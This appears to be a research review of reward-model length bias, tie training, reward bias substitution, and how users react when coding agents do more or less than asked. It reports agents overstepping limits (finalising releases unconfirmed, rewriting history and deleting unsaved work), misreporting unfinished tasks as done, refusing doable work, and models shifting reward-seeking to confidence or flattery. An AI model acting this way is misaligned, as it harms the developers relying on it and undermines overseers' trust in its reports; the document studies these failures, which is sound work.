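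Adding ties lowers the weight on length without changing the weight on quality, at least in the linear version of the problem that Moya and colleagues solve. In the worked example, if a developer adds one tie for every ordinary pair, with lengths that vary just as much, the weight on length falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and best-of-16 sampling lengthens answers by 0.26 standard deviations instead of 0.51. With three ties per ordinary pair, the weight falls to 0.075. Moya and colleagues also report that ties reduced large language models' reliance on spurious features without lowering accuracy on data like the training data.

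Many ties have little effect, so choosing them well saves effort. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) kept only the ties for which the model's scores differed most. They trained a small Llama model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, happened to go with better hotels. They then tested it on data where that link was reversed. The model was right 74.6% of the time with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ones. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%.

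Neither task involved length, which is a harder case. A program can change a hotel's age without making the hotel any better or worse. But padding an answer takes more of the reader's time, so the padded version may deserve to lose, while a version with more useful detail may deserve to win. To build a pair that should tie, the developer has to know how much length people want, and the preference data did not establish that.

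A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the first tie paper, raised a more general version of this problem, arguing that developers can observe only whether two answers look equally good to a careful judge, not whether they are. The person who replied agreed that ties can't correct errors that the careful judge also makes, but said they can reduce reliance on features that fool only a hasty judge.

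### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Removing a reward for length can strengthen the effect of another bias that the reward was offsetting. Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 0.3 and a confident tone a weight of 0.2, and the two have a correlation of −0.4, because hedges such as "this may depend on" take up words. If all the features are normally distributed and β is 1, the exact training solution raises confidence by its own weight plus the correlation times the weight on length, or 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.08 standard deviations. If a developer removes the weight on length and leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, confidence rises by 0.2, two and a half times as much. With a weight of −0.3 on length, it rises by 0.32.

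Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To look for it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the newer reward models, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
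| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, with no apparent drop in multiple-choice accuracy. But on open questions the model was wrong more often and slightly more confident. The penalty caused these changes, since training without one left accuracy and confidence close to where they started. It is less certain that the model began seeking reward through confidence instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained model earned more of its reward from sounding sure, and the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy. An overly harsh penalty might have done similar harm without such a shift. The runs also varied considerably, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty.

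A penalty on length could also favour replies that flatter the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users who had described a dispute and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the prompt. In the training run above, though, the penalty made no significant difference to how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

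Standard benchmarks can miss such side effects because they test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training pushes the language model towards new answers that the reward model now scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a real fix from a bias that has moved. With the same reward model and the same benchmark results, the bias may be fixed or may have moved, depending on which language model the developer trains.

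They show a related failure in a published correction that fits a curve to the relation between score and length across all answers and subtracts it from the scores. On general instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all the requests were pooled. But among answers to the same request, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Best-of-n sampling compares answers to one request, so the pooled improvement had little bearing on which answers it would choose.

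Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward-model biases and found that none had reported enough evidence to rule out substitution, in which correcting one bias leads a model to exploit another. They recommend trying each correction in a short training run or best-of-n test, then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers as well as their accuracy. For agents, the measurements would also have to cover edits, tool calls and permissions, because an agent penalized only for words could still earn reward by doing more.

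## How do users react when a coding agent does more than they asked?

Users complain when a coding agent does more than they asked, but they complain more often about ignored instructions and about agents that report unfinished work as done. The evidence comes mainly from logs of real coding sessions, where a developer's next message often shows what they thought of the agent's work. These reactions are a rougher signal than pairwise comparisons because the developer saw only one result, but they come from people who have to keep or undo the work.

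### Collecting the complaints

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They found 14,789 of the sessions by searching GitHub for chat histories that developers had saved with a tool called SpecStory and published with their projects. The other 5,785 came from the first release of the *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, and about 60% took place in a code editor such as Cursor. The rest took place at the command line, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code.

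Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole, because a complaint may refer to an instruction several messages earlier, and had to support each episode with quotations from the log. This produced 29,896 candidate episodes. Many were unsound because the developer hadn't objected or the log couldn't confirm the agent's supposed mistake. A second pass removed 13,778 candidates, leaving 16,118.

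Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. Annotators rated how completely the model had caught the valid episodes in 30 sessions, averaging 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by kind of complaint. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' agreed answers 84% of the time, while the two experts' first answers matched each other 79% of the time. Only about ten of those 100 episodes would have involved overreach, so the accuracy of that label is less certain.

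An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | At the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
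| Overreached | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Overreach therefore accounts for about 1,640 episodes, or roughly eight for every hundred sessions.

### What overreach looks like

Tang and colleagues attribute 67% of the overreach episodes to the agent widening the scope of the task. Often the agent takes a question as permission to edit. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent assumed landscape was a mistake and changed the document to 4:3, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape and had only asked for an explanation. In other cases the agent is given a narrow task and adds infrastructure or architectural changes that nobody requested. The agent had also misread the developer's intent in 39% of the overreach episodes, so many of these agents may have been trying to do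 what they thought the developer wanted.

Tang and colleagues count some complaints about doing too much as broken instructions, because the developer had stated a limit. One developer wanted a small database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Others asked for minimal scripts and got extra checks on data they had already validated. The 10.2% therefore understates how often developers objected to excess, though the published categories don't allow a corrected total.

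Developers were more likely to take over the work themselves after overreach than after any other kind of breakdown (13.3% of cases, compared with 5.5% overall). Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking an undo button is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse. However, the 13.3% appears to cover only episodes with a resolution visible in the log, which are 9.3% of all episodes. If the same share of overreach episodes had a visible resolution, the figure is based on about 20 takeovers.

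Of all breakdowns, 90.5% wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but did no damage to the software, and another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Overreach was rarely serious, but most of the 11 episodes that caused hard-to-reverse damage involved an agent exceeding its authority. For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved to it.

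Complaints of all kinds became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026. Overreach made up a shrinking share of them, while the shares for broken instructions and false reports grew. The fall in overreach was clear in editor sessions but not statistically significant at the command line. It is unclear from the logs whether agents became more restrained or developers stopped bothering to object.

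### When agents do too little

Tang and colleagues have no category for doing too little, so complaints about it appear in other categories. The broken instructions category includes complaints from developers who told an agent not to ask for confirmation and had to repeat themselves because it kept asking. It also includes the reverse complaint, from developers who wanted to approve each task before the agent marked it as done but didn't get the chance. Agents also declined work they could have done. One refused to take a screenshot although it had a browser tool for it.

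Unfinished work appears mostly as false reporting, which is more than twice as common as overreach. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent reported that all ten tasks were done, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. A rater who judged only the agent's message would think the job was finished. Not every false report involves missing work, since an agent may finish a task badly and still announce success.

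Logs probably record missing work less reliably than extra work. A developer who receives half a feature can ask for the other half, and that message looks like an ordinary new request. In about 4,900 of the discarded episodes (35.7%), the extracting model suspected that the agent hadn't carried out a task. The second pass dropped these because the agent might have done the work outside the recorded conversation. Another 1,800 or so came from sessions that ended before the agent could finish. In about 2,060, the model suspected an unrequested action to which the developer hadn't objected. All of these were the model's suspicions rather than developers' complaints, and many were presumably wrong. Still, it was much more often unclear from the logs whether an agent had done enough than whether it had done too much.

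### Pushback and surviving code in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues define pushback more broadly and find much more of it. They count any correction, rejection or report of a failure, even when the user was only supplying information that the agent lacked. The September 2026 version of their dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Together, the two affected 50.2% of prompts. Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages in the command-line sessions they studied.

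Much of the pushback is therefore ordinary steering. An AI judge gave 87.5% of the SWE-chat sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Combining the breakdown rates with the shares in the table gives about 0.4 complaints of overreach per 100 messages at the command line and 1.5 in an editor, where developers watch the agent more closely.

Interruptions are a more specific signal because the user has seen enough to stop the agent mid-task. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, its introductory document. The agent began running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Interruptions are also especially common when the agent moves from planning to acting. The command Claude Code uses to leave its planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

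The agents stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. That figure seems to count only questions asked through a built-in tool, so it may miss cases where an agent ends its message by asking whether to continue. It doesn't suggest that users in general get too many questions, although some clearly find the ones they get unnecessary.

Users also react by deleting code without comment. Baumann and colleagues reconstructed each line that an agent wrote and checked whether it reached a commit, a set of changes saved to the project's history. In the April 2026 version of the dataset, 44.3% of the lines survived, and in the September version 59.4% did. Of every 100 lines in the later version, the agent replaced about 8 and the user deleted about 30. Excluding the lines the agent replaced, 65.4% survived.

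It's unclear whether the rise from 44.3% to 59.4% means that agents now write less code that people don't want, because the dataset changed a great deal between the two versions. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase could come from different users and tools. Code can also survive because users check it less. When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the agents' output was better in those sessions or users checked it less carefully.

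A deleted line may have been wrong or meant only for testing, rather than surplus. Deletions are usually real rejections, though: in a manual check of 100, the code didn't reappear in any form in 92 cases. Survival rates are probably too high, because sessions in which the user abandons the agent's output entirely never enter the dataset.

### Predicting what users will object to

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tried to predict users' reactions to agents they had never worked with. It built a simulated user from each of 89 recorded sessions. Resending a user's old messages to a new agent doesn't work, because the user may have objected to something the new agent never does. A language model listed the user's wishes, what had prompted each one and what would satisfy it. The simulated user then checked the new agent's actions against the list and wrote the next message.

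The simulated users' wording was only moderately accurate. An AI judge scored their replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to what the real users wrote at the same point, and 44.9 when they had to write three replies in a row. A rival simulator that had the real user's later messages in its prompt scored slightly lower, at 51.3 and 40.4.

In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of an agent. They told one to avoid the actions that the real user had pushed back on, and the other to repeat them. Each replay earned the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the user had to send after the opening request:

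score = goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

If an agent met 80% of the goals and needed three messages where the real user had sent five, it scored 80 × 6/4 = 120. Under this rule, an agent loses points if it overreaches and has to undo its work, or if it keeps stopping for needless confirmation. The version that avoided the disputed actions won 66.3% of the time, with 52 wins, 23 losses and 14 ties, each counted as half a win. With three other simulators, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

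Past pushback therefore helps predict what would burden the same user in the same task. It is less clear how far this carries over to new tasks, because the winning agent was explicitly told what to avoid. Kim and colleagues also didn't separate overreach from other causes of pushback.

In 52% of the replays, the simulated users asked at least once for work that the real user never requested, such as another review or a repeat of the tests. The rival simulators did this in 45% to 70% of replays. A developer who replaced real users with simulated ones might therefore reward an agent for extra checks that people don't want.

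### Do maintainers merge larger changes less often?

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. Their decision is a clearer judgment of the work than a chat message, and it often comes from someone other than the person who set the agent to work. If people dislike expansive work, we would expect maintainers to merge large pull requests less often.

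Maintainers merge coding agents' larger pull requests slightly less often than their smaller ones. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, of which maintainers merged 71%. A random unmerged pull request changed more lines than a random merged one about 58% of the time, and more files about 55% of the time. The effect is about as large as the preference for longer answers in chat, but in the opposite direction. The comparison is loose because the pull requests answered different requests.

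The paper's text also puts the drop in the odds of merging at about 1% per extra line, which would be a huge effect, but the coefficient it reports works out to about 0.3% per thousand lines. A few very large pull requests can distort this kind of calculation, so the comparison of random pairs is a better guide.

The kind of task could explain part of the difference in size. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 84.0% of agents' routine maintenance changes and 82.1% of their documentation changes, but only 66.1% of their new features and 55.4% of their performance improvements. New features usually take more code than documentation fixes, so large changes might fail more often because the tasks are harder. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found a similar pattern in 9,428 agent pull requests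 to Python projects. Maintainers generally merged changes for narrow, well-defined tasks more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the project.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) avoids much of this problem by looking only at attempts to make software faster. Across 1,102 such fixes, the median merged one changed 90 lines and the median rejected one changed 159. Size still mattered after controlling for the cause of the slowness, the project's past merge rate and the author's standing in the project. Maintainers also strongly favored fixes that mostly removed code over fixes that mostly added it (odds ratio 10.5). This is the best evidence here that reviewers prefer a smaller change for its own sake, though even within one kind of task a larger fix may address a harder problem.

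Other studies are less consistent. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent. But Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found no significant link between merging and the number of files or directories an agent changed, after accounting for the number of commits. Each extra commit lowered the odds of a merge by about 5%. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), each extra commit instead multiplied the odds by 2.11 for GitHub Copilot and 1.57 for OpenAI's Codex, but lowered them by 7% for Devin. Commits are a poor measure of how much an agent changed, because a pull request also gains commits when a reviewer is interested enough to ask for revisions.

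Pull requests are seldom rejected because of their size. Ehsani and colleagues sorted 562 unmerged pull requests by hand. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated tests. Only 24 contained unwanted features, a category that includes excessive changes. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review", and asked for smaller pieces. Fifteen pull requests were incomplete. Explicit rejections for doing too much and for doing too little were both rare, and the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

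Agents' pull requests don't look bloated next to people's either. Pham and Ghaleb found medians of 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that agents' merged changes were smaller than people's and touched fewer files. But Goel and colleagues found that agents changed more than twice as many lines as developers did. The findings probably differ because Goel and colleagues compared solutions to the same problems, while people may give agents smaller jobs on GitHub.

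### What the complaints leave out

Developers don't complain about everything they dislike. Tang and colleagues think their logs capture overreach and violated instructions more fully than small coding errors, which developers often fix in the editor without comment. That would make overreach look like a larger share of all breakdowns than it is. But developers can only complain about extra actions they notice, so the logs may also miss some overreach.

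The 2,060 discarded episodes of unrequested action outnumber the 1,640 confirmed episodes of overreach. In each discarded episode, the extracting model flagged an action as unrequested, but the developer did not object. Some developers may have approved, while others may not have noticed or may have thought the action too minor to mention. The model may also have been wrong about what the developer had asked for. It was instructed to look for objections, so it probably left many more unrequested actions unflagged than it flagged.

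Pull requests have the same gap. Farrag found that only 30% of agents' pull requests received a comment thread on specific code, the same share as for people's. A merge without comments might follow a careful review or a quick glance. Pham and Ghaleb found that 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents introduced were later removed, compared with 4.1% of those that people introduced. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. They think part of the difference arises because agents do more work on tests and documentation, which change quickly. Merge records would still count all of this code as accepted.

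Simulated users have the same problem. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted any outcome they didn't object to, and their simulated users ignore anything the real user never reacted to. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the real user never mentioned comments, the simulated user won't react to them.

None of these datasets records users who were glad to get the extra work. A developer who asked for the one-character bug fix and also received three useful tests has little reason to mention the tests, but one who finds that a renamed variable clashes with a colleague's work will probably complain. Complaint rates therefore can't show what share of unrequested work was unwelcome. To find out, researchers would have to ask developers about each unrequested change, including the ones they kept.

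## Does a taste for long answers carry over to expansive action?

A taste for long answers carries over to code changes weakly at most, and its effect on whole agent runs is still unknown. When developers accept a suggested snippet into their own file, they slightly favor the longer one, about as much as chat voters do. When researchers compared developers with AI judges, the judges gave more credit for explanations and apparently less for clarity in the code itself. Nearly all of this evidence concerns small pieces of code, which leave an AI system little room to overreach.

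### Two arguments about transfer

A taste for long answers could carry over to expansive action because raters who take an answer's length as a sign of effort when they can't check it may judge a large patch or a long log of commands the same way. In the bug example, a rater who doesn't run the code or know the project may well conclude that the agent with the large fix took more care.

Length bias could also affect which actions are rewarded, because an agent that does more has more to report in its written summary. "Fixed the loop condition" is four words, while describing a refactor, a new name and tests takes a paragraph. A reward model that scores long text higher would then favour the expansive agent, even if raters had no preference between the patches themselves.

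In the earlier worked example, picking the best of 16 answers made the chosen answer 0.51 standard deviations longer than average. Suppose the reward model instead scores an agent's summaries of its work, and summary length and patch size have a correlation of 0.5 across the agent's attempts at one task. If patch size has no other link to the score, the winning patch is about 0.25 standard deviations larger than average, even though the reward model scored only the summaries.

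The argument against carry-over is that extra actions burden the user more than extra words. A reader can skip an unneeded paragraph, but an unneeded action changes the user's files, and someone has to review it and then keep it or undo it. Raters who consider that extra work could like detailed answers and still dislike large changes. The GitHub records are loosely consistent with this argument, since maintainers merged agents' larger pull requests slightly less often than smaller ones.

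Which argument is right probably depends on whether raters notice the extra work and feel its burden while judging. Someone who reads only the summary finds the mention of a refactor reassuring because they don't have to check the forty extra lines, as they would if they were merging the patch.

### How TRACE compares developers with AI judges

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method for finding which qualities of code sway developers and which sway AI judges. The paper uses about 500 pairs of outputs in each of three settings, and a developer had already chosen between the outputs in each pair.

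The code completions came from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose editor extension shows developers two suggested continuations at the cursor and lets them accept one with a keystroke. The requested edits came from *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where developers highlight code, type an instruction and pick one of two rewrites. The chat answers came from Arena's public votes.

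Mittal and colleagues then asked 13 judges to predict each choice. Seven were general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were models trained specifically for judging, and two were reward models. To explain the choices, the researchers took three steps:

1. GPT-4o listed differences between the outputs in a sample of pairs, and three engineers explained their own preferences on 30 pairs per setting. A language model merged these notes into ten criteria for each setting.
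2. GPT-5.1 marked which output in each pair better met each criterion, or marked them as equal.
3. A logistic regression estimated how much weight developers gave each criterion, and a separate regression did the same for each judge.

A weight of 0.5 means that, other things being equal, meeting the criterion raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%. Comparing a judge's weights with the developers' shows where their tastes differ.

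| | Completion | Requested edit | Coding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines by which the two outputs differ (median) | 5 | 9 | 123 |
| Best AI judge's agreement with the developer | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Human annotators' agreement with the developer (30 pairs) | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The judges' figures count only pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, and chance is 50%. The best judges therefore beat chance by 6 to 18 points, though the 56.1% for edits may be no better than chance. That score belongs to Skywork Critic, one of the specialised judges. Its other published score implies that it was consistent on only about 285 of the 500 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 62%. It was also the best of 13 judges, so its score may be partly luck. Even the human annotators matched the original developer on only 20 of 30 edits, so these choices may depend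 largely on things outside the code, such as the developer's project or habits.

### Explanations in chat, clarity in edits

In coding chat, AI judges gave detailed explanations of the code more weight than developers did. The gap was statistically significant for GPT-5 (+0.36), o3-mini (+0.33), GPT-4o (+0.30) and Skywork Critic (+0.28). Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges prefer longer explanations and developers prefer shorter ones. The judges' instructions told them not to let length influence the verdict.

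Mittal and colleagues kept requests that resembled an edit or a repair and dropped those that mainly asked for an explanation. A developer who wants a fix has less use for a long account of it, so the result is a poor guide to chat in general, where people lean towards longer answers. It is a better guide to what people want when they ask an agent to do a job. The result also weakens one premise of the argument against carry-over, because developers don't seem to treat extra text as harmless.

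Requested edits seem to show the opposite pattern. Developers gave more weight than the AI judges did to explicitness and clarity, which favours descriptive names and documentation. In the paper's example, the clear version names a variable "active_users" and adds a comment, while the unclear one names it "a". Mittal and colleagues suggest that AI judges check whether the model made the requested change correctly and minimally, while developers also see an edit as a chance to improve the code. If so, preference data from developers would reward going a little beyond the request, while data from AI judges would reward restraint.

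The evidence for this reading is thin. Only three judges differed significantly from developers on clarity in edits. DeepSeek-R1 (−0.53) and Llama-3.1-70B (−0.43) gave it less weight than developers did, while Skywork Critic gave it more (+0.49). With 13 judges and ten criteria, the edit setting involves 130 comparisons. Six or seven of these would look significant by chance, and six did. The chat setting produced 13 significant differences, four of them from judges that overweighted explanations, which is harder to attribute to chance. In both settings, though, every judge was compared with the same estimate of developers' preferences, so an error in that estimate would look like a bias the judges share.

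Some of the criteria relate much more closely to how much a system changes. In chat, one rewards answers that make only the requested change, and the paper contrasts a small patch with "a full redesign". The edit setting has criteria for brevity and for following instructions strictly. No judge differed significantly from developers on any of these. The published gaps are differences between the judges' and developers' weights, so they can't show whether both groups favour restraint or both ignore it.

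Across all the edits, no AI judge's weight on robustness (how well code handles errors and odd inputs) differed significantly from the developers' either. Extra error handling is a common unrequested addition, and some developers in the complaint logs objected to checks on data they had already validated. Mittal and colleagues do illustrate their paper with an edit in which the developer preferred more comments and less error handling, while an AI judge preferred the reverse.

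### What developers accept into their own files

Code completion is the closest thing to action in these datasets, because voting for a completion inserts it into the developer's file. Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users of the Copilot Arena extension. They added length to the Bradley–Terry formula alongside each model's strength, as LMSYS did for chat, and also added response time. Length had a coefficient of 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

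In an otherwise even match, a completion that is one unit longer on the length measure therefore wins 55% of the time, compared with 56% in LMSYS's chat votes. The paper describes the measure only as a normalised difference. If it works the way LMSYS's does, a completion twice as long as its rival would win about 52% of the time.

This is the best evidence for carry-over, since the developers had to work with the code, but a preference for length is only one explanation. Developers may also choose longer completions because they finish the job and leave less to type. The regression accounts for the strength of each model but not for whether each completion was correct. Mittal and colleagues give an example of useful extra code from a developer writing a function that counts, for each day, how many days in a row a stock price had been no higher than that day's. The developer chose the completion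 that set the first day's value explicitly, while five of eight judges chose the one that left it out.

The extension also limits each completion to 20 lines by default, all at one place in one file. Developers who disliked both suggestions could keep typing without voting. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, so completions that annoyed developers by their size would mostly be missing from the data.

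Requested edits also limit how much a model can do. The EDIT-Bench extension sends the model the surrounding file but asks it to rewrite only the code the developer selected. The median selection was 138 tokens, in files that typically ran to about 4,500. A model can return a bloated rewrite of those few lines, but it can't edit a second file, install a package or delete anything. Chi and colleagues collected 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users and turned some of them into a benchmark. It measures whether a model's code passes tests, not the size of the edit.

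An option's position on the screen affects these votes more than its length does. In EDIT-Bench, 50.8% of votes went to the left-hand rewrite, 34.6% to the right-hand one and 14.6% to neither, so 59.5% of users who picked one chose the left. In Copilot Arena, users took the top completion 86% of the time, usually within about six seconds. To deal with this, Mittal and colleagues kept, of the completion votes, only those for the lower suggestion, assuming that those users had compared the two.

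### Same program, more of something

The larger fix in the bug example reorganises the function as well as adding tests, and a separate study directly tested preferences for that kind of extra change. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in one respect: commenting, division into functions, readability or computational complexity. For commenting and division into functions, they started from a sparse program, had a language model write a fuller version and reviewed the result by hand. Seventy-three experts rated the pairs, with three experts per pair, on a six-point scale from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other.

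The experts disagreed almost as much as if they had picked ratings at random from the six-point scale, which would give an average difference of 1.94 points. Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.93 points on average when the programs differed in commenting, and by 1.81 when they differed in how they were divided into functions. One pair contained two versions of a short program for Fibonacci numbers, one with a few comments and the other with a comment on nearly every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparsely commented one.

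These measures show how much experts disagree, not which way they lean on average, but they suggest that an average would hide much of that disagreement. In a separate survey of 25 engineers, most agreed that the right choice depends on the project's requirements. A reward model trained on pooled votes can't learn this unless the data describes the project. Otherwise, it would apply the majority's preference to everyone, or whichever preference the mix of raters happened to favour.

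AI models were a poor substitute for the experts, and most chose the extremes of the scale far more often than people did. Mokhova and colleagues also asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that matched the descriptions. The two choices agreed in only 25% of cases for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, while choosing at random would give 50%. An AI judge that chooses the description of a small, simple change may therefore still pick the bigger change when it sees the code.

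In two of the paper's examples, the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One program did only that, while the other also calculated two numbers that weren't part of the task. GPT-5 strongly preferred the plain program both times and gave the extra work as one reason, and five of the six expert ratings leaned the same way. These examples are only illustrations, since Mokhova and colleagues drew them from pairs on which at least one expert had disagreed with GPT-5.

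### When raters can run the code

Reading code to judge it is slow, and raters who can't tell what a program does may go by how the code looks. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) let users run both programs before voting, so they could click through a web page or play a game. It kept 4,731 votes from conversations of at least two turns in which the code had run.

They then asked 15 AI models to predict the votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with results such as screenshots and error messages. Thirteen of the 15 became more accurate. On a three-way choice (either program or a tie), GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two models from the InternVL3 family got worse, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to trouble combining images with text.

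Judges may therefore choose the larger program partly because they can't see the result, and showing it to them should reduce any reliance on size as a cue. But a screenshot shows extra features without the extra code, so a judge might reward an agent for adding a button that nobody asked for and never notice the 300 lines behind it. BigCodeArena can't settle the question for agents either, because its users mostly asked for new web pages, games and diagrams, and a program written from scratch has no existing files to disturb.

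### Whole agent runs

An agent run contains far more than a snippet does, including the files the agent read, the commands it tried, the edits it made and its final message. The most direct form of carry-over is a preference for the longer of two runs whether or not the extra steps add anything, which *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls trajectory-length bias.

KC's test takes a correct run and makes a copy that repeats some steps unnecessarily at the end. A judge compares the two in both orders, and the bias score is the share of verdicts that favour the padded run. The padded run is deliberately made worse, so a good judge should score close to zero, and 50% would mean that it can't tell the difference. KC's software can show the judge either a compact list of the tool calls or the full record, including the agent's reasoning.

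KC reports results for text but none for agent runs. It padded answers with repeated sentences and tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from 40 judgments based on ten reference answers, so the English one represents three mistakes.

Even a full set of agent results would cover only repeated steps, the crudest kind of excess. A judge can spot a repeated step by comparing two lines, but an unneeded refactor that looks sensible, an unnecessary search or a permission that the agent requested and barely used is harder to spot. Repeated steps also don't change the user's files, so a judge could pass KC's test and still favour agents that change too much.

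Complaint logs and merge records do cover whole runs, but they don't compare two runs on the same request.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would show raters pairs of agent runs with equal results and different footprints. Researchers could build most of these pairs by trimming each patch with Goel and colleagues' block-removal method for as long as the task's tests still pass, then matching the original with the trimmed version. Someone who knows the project would have to confirm that both patches do what the request asked, because passing the tests doesn't guarantee it.

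Each kind of excess needs its own comparison pairs. The pairs in one set could differ only in added tests, those in another only in a refactor, and those in a third only in the number of files changed. In a fourth set, the patches would be identical, but one agent would have made more tool calls or obtained wider access while producing its patch. Raters may like the added tests but dislike the refactor, and a single average would hide that difference, much as a word count doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding.

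The experiment should also vary what raters see. One group would get only the agent's closing summary, a second the patch, and a third the full log. For half of the pairs in each group, the researchers would rewrite the summaries to the same length. Three outcomes would be especially informative:

- If the larger run wins only when its summary is longer, raters are rewarding words, and the bias reaches the agent's actions through its reports.
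- If it still wins when the summaries match and raters can see the patch, they are rewarding the extra work itself.
- If it wins on summaries but loses once raters see the patch, the cost of reviewing matters, and preference data pushes an agent in different directions depending on how the developer collected it.

The raters should include people who maintain the project, hired programmers who don't, AI judges and reward models. Showing the runs in random order would keep a bias toward the first option from distorting the result, and a tie option would let raters report no preference.

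Small effects take many judgments to detect. With 500 independent votes, as many as Mittal and colleagues had in each setting, a 55% win rate has a 95% interval of about 51% to 59%. An 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size requires about 780 votes per condition, and more if several people rate the same pair.

The direction of even a small preference matters because training can amplify it. In the bug example with β at 0.1, a 55% win rate for the large fix would lead the agent to write it about 88% of the time, and a 45% win rate about 12% of the time.

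## What does a rater miss by judging a result on the spot?

A rater who judges an agent's work immediately can see that the code is tidier, but not the conflict with a colleague's work that will appear next week. Such judgments tend to reward extras that look good right away and undervalue those that help later, such as some tests. Agents' code seems to need somewhat more fixing than people's code once it is in a project, though most changes cause no trouble that researchers can trace. In chat, ratings became a much better guide to what helped the user when researchers delayed the judgment.

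### A visible benefit and a later cost

Suppose an unrequested action has a benefit v that the rater can see and a cost c that arrives later. The rater notices the cost with probability d. On average:

- the rater sees a gain of v − d × c
- the user gets v − c

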